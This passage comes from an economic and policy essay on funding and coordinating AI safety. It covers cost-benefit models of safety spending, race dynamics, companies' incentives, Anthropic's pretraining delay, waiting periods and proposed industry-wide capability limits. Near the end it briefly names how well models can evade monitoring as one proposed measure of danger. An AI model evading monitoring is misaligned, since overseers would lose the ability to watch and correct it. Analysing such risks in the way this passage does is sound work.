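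These small shares do not by themselves prove underprovision. Suppose the leader in the earlier example has a budget of 1,000 and spends 10, or 1%, on safety. With the values in the table, that is too little. If the second and third units were worth only 6 and 2 to everybody combined, the same 1% would be exactly right. Whether spending is adequate depends on how much good the next unit would do, which the share doesn't measure. For the same reason, the growth in grants doesn't show that spending is now adequate.

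Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal". They compare a future in which AI might destroy humanity with one in which people give up part of their consumption every year to make AI safe. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. But they assume that the payment removes the danger completely, so they estimate the value of safety without estimating how much safety another billion dollars would buy.

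### Jones's estimate

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the effectiveness of spending into account. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk of extinction with diminishing returns:

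δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The variable x is the share of GDP spent, δ(x) is the risk that remains after that spending, and δ₀ is the risk without any spending. The parameter φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. People in the model weigh lost consumption against a better chance of survival, and they care only about their own lives, not future generations.

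In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Since the right parameters are very uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

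The baseline recommendation looks much too high on Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count only one year of lost consumption, although the spending reduces risk for ten. The simulations use the same model, so their results are probably too high as well.

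A smaller budget can still be worthwhile if the risk is larger. On the baseline assumptions, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, and the reduction in risk would be worth about $3,300. If the risk were 5%, the reduction would be worth about $17,000. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

One percent of American GDP is around $300 billion a year, or over 150 times the grants expected in 2026. Even if the right amount were a tenth of that, it would be far more than philanthropists now give. Company and government spending would close some of the gap, though, and Jones's "mitigation" could include measures other than research. Most importantly, Jones assumes, without data, how effective the spending would be.

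Gan's model has the same limitation. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if a company develops AI at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid progress. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

Neither model includes free riding. Jones treats the population as a single decision-maker, and Gan has a regulator choose for one company, so both estimate what would be worth buying if someone could decide for everyone. Jones notes that AI companies' actions hugely affect outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the money on safety research.

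## Where the views part: adoption, private incentives and restraint

More money would buy more safety research, but research protects people only if the developers of dangerous AI use it. Whether one careful developer is enough depends on how much power the first superintelligence gives its owner.

### Is one good solution enough?

The 2016 post's comparison with an asteroid works best if the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If its owner can stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, only that owner needs a working safety method. Safety is then a single-best-effort good, although someone still has to get the method to the developer who finishes first and persuade them to use it.

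If many developers can build superintelligence and none can stop the others, safety is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose four careful developers each run a 1% risk of catastrophe and a fifth runs a 20% risk. If a careful developer finishes first and stops the rest, the total risk is 1%. If all five build, and their risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 23%. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers that total only to 22%, while halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 14%.

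Inventing a safety method and applying it are also different tasks. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and one success was enough for the invention, but eradicating the disease took until 1977.

At present the followers are close behind. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most and usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a careful publisher can't ensure that it stays safe.

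The Singapore scientists add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting developers to adopt it and building safeguards that users can't remove. In such cases, wider use of existing methods would help more than another breakthrough.

A short lead could still be decisive, because a few months may make a large difference in capability if AI takes over most AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In that case the leader wouldn't have to stop anyone, as long as the defences were ready before the others caught up.

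Cybersecurity is an early test of this. The Singapore scientists report that new models have increased the number of known vulnerabilities in some critical software by over 1,000%. They say similar abilities will probably spread within months, partly through open models. One developer's lead protects everybody if defenders can fix the flaws before that happens, but otherwise safety depends on the developers behind it.

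### Better safety methods can increase the risk

Developers who adopt a safety method may use it to take bigger risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. A state can wait and learn more, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy a more capable version. The more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

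Suppose a state would lose 100 in a disaster and gain an extra 10 by deploying the capable version instead of the modest one. The modest version has a 2% chance of disaster and the capable one 20%. The capable version adds an expected loss of 18, which is more than the extra 10, so the state deploys the modest version. Researchers then halve the capable version's chance of disaster to 10%. The added expected loss is now only 8, so the state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. Further research will lower it again, but it has to fall below 2% before the world is better off than at the start.

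Between bitter enemies, the same research can reduce risk as intended. If the capable version is worth an extra 25, the state deploys it even at a 20% risk, so halving its danger halves the risk. Enmity itself never makes anyone safer in the model, but Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because the states are already taking the greatest risks.

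Stafford and colleagues also qualify Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are the most dangerous. A state far behind tends to give up, but one slightly behind a bitter enemy may still win by cutting corners. The danger falls if that state catches up.

The model shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. For AI, the evidence would have to come from developers' decisions, such as whether a new safeguard leads them to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

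### Will companies pay for safety themselves?

Some safety work pays for itself. The Singapore Consensus counts doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so a company that removes those doubts should sell more. Amodei describes another incentive, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

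This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the strategy can only work for practices that recruits and customers know about. Amodei accepts that competition can also lower standards. In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow down so that prevention could keep up.

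Other safety work brings few sales, because customers gain little from tests of whether a model would help someone attack a third party, or from precautions against a model misbehaving inside the company before release.

Rivals produce some of this work together. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research. But agreeing on priorities takes far fewer resources than doing the research.

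A company's total safety budget combines profitable and unprofitable work, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the unprofitable work shrinks when a rival catches up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power. If several companies published such figures and listed the unprofitable safety work separately, outsiders could check for this effect.

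### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

That separation is hard to make because much safety research also improves the product. Ren and colleagues examined the overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024), which Blomquist and colleagues cite. They scored each language model's general capability using ordinary benchmarks and compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. There were exceptions, such as a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons, on which more capable models did worse.

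If a safety problem shrinks whenever models improve, companies will work on it for commercial reasons, so the underfunding argument is weaker for that part of the field. Public money is more useful for problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

Information that helps evaluators assess risk can also help developers speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

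Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that developers can separate from capabilities, such as shutdown mechanisms, incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. Their examples of work entangled with capabilities include technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable AI. Companies have a reason to fund the entangled work, because it improves their products, but also a reason to keep it secret. They can publish the separable work at less risk, but it earns them less.

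The Singapore Consensus replies that rivals can share certain safety advances without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its examples include verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, and it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This is convincing for a common way of reporting accidents. But the METR case shows that the exception can be large, because METR was doing a risk evaluation, one of the listed examples. The case also shows a partial solution, where a trusted intermediary sees the secrets and publishes only the conclusions, as Blomquist and colleagues recommend.

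### Who is responsible for a shared good?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could make companies invest less in it, since everyone would expect them to give away what they had paid to discover. They also worry that treating safety as a shared responsibility could reduce pressure on the few companies and governments that build the most advanced AI.

Public funding can be wasted in this way. In the earlier example with three units of research, the leading developer bought the first unit for its own benefit. If a global fund had paid for that unit instead, it would have spent 10 and the world would have had no more research than before. The fund adds research only if it buys the second and third units. Comparing companies' own spending before and after such a fund began would show how much of their work it had replaced.

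The worry about responsibility shows a weakness in the asteroid comparison. Countries facing an asteroid only have to decide who will pay to deflect it, because nobody caused it. AI developers, however, create the danger that safety research reduces. Economists call this a negative externality, and usually recommend making the party that causes the harm bear the cost, through taxes, liability or regulation. Governments can do that and still pay for research that no single developer would fund.

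Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which keep it clear who has to do what. Nuclear safety developed that way. The accident at Three Mile Island first led to improvements within the United States, which later contributed to international standards.

### One company slows down

The 2016 post treated restraint as a problem for governments. Companies still lead AI development, and many of their employees want a way to slow it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

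In November, Anthropic slowed down to some degree on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

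Both descriptions may be accurate, because Amodei was considering what Anthropic loses by delaying, while Lifland was considering how much time the world gains. The 2–3 day figure also excludes any benefit from better security and alignment, which the delay was meant to improve.

Restraint by one party usually leaves that party worse off. In the earlier example with three countries, each ended at minus 3 when they all broke the rule. If one country keeps the rule while the others break it, that country falls to minus 8 and the other two rise to plus 1. The combined total improves a little, from minus 9 to minus 6, but the country that keeps the rule is the only one that loses. If all three kept it, each would end at 0.

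Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60–90 days. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates the effects using the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

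| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

Lifland's figures assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, not just slow down.

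Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's group thinks many years are necessary, and wants to pause AI research and development while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei thinks American companies lead by 6–12 months. To take an extra year or two without losing that lead, they would need to extend it or secure Chinese cooperation. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety and to keep its export controls.

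### Companies propose a shared limit

On the day the news of Anthropic's delay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would be mutual restraint, but it would also build in the behaviour that Stafford and colleagues warn about, since every improvement in safeguards would permit a more capable model.

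Companies can keep such an agreement only if they can tell when someone has broken it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is a way of expressing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training.

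Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss, because it does not register what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models:

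| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, which was less capable. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks might be more dangerous. Companies could manipulate the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. And because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels.

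Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for measurements other than loss. A combination would describe the danger better, but it would give companies more to argue about when one seemed to exceed the limit, whereas the nuclear taboo's bright line rules out such arguments.

The agreements companies have signed are weaker. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House was considering making the commitments binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*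 (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve how companies check their models, but it doesn't require them to slow down.

In November several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, so some of the signatories' strongest competitors have made no promise of restraint under it.

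A leader might be able to persuade its rivals to hold back by offering them something in return. *The IAEA Solution* presents a model in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because both sides prefer it to a race. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.
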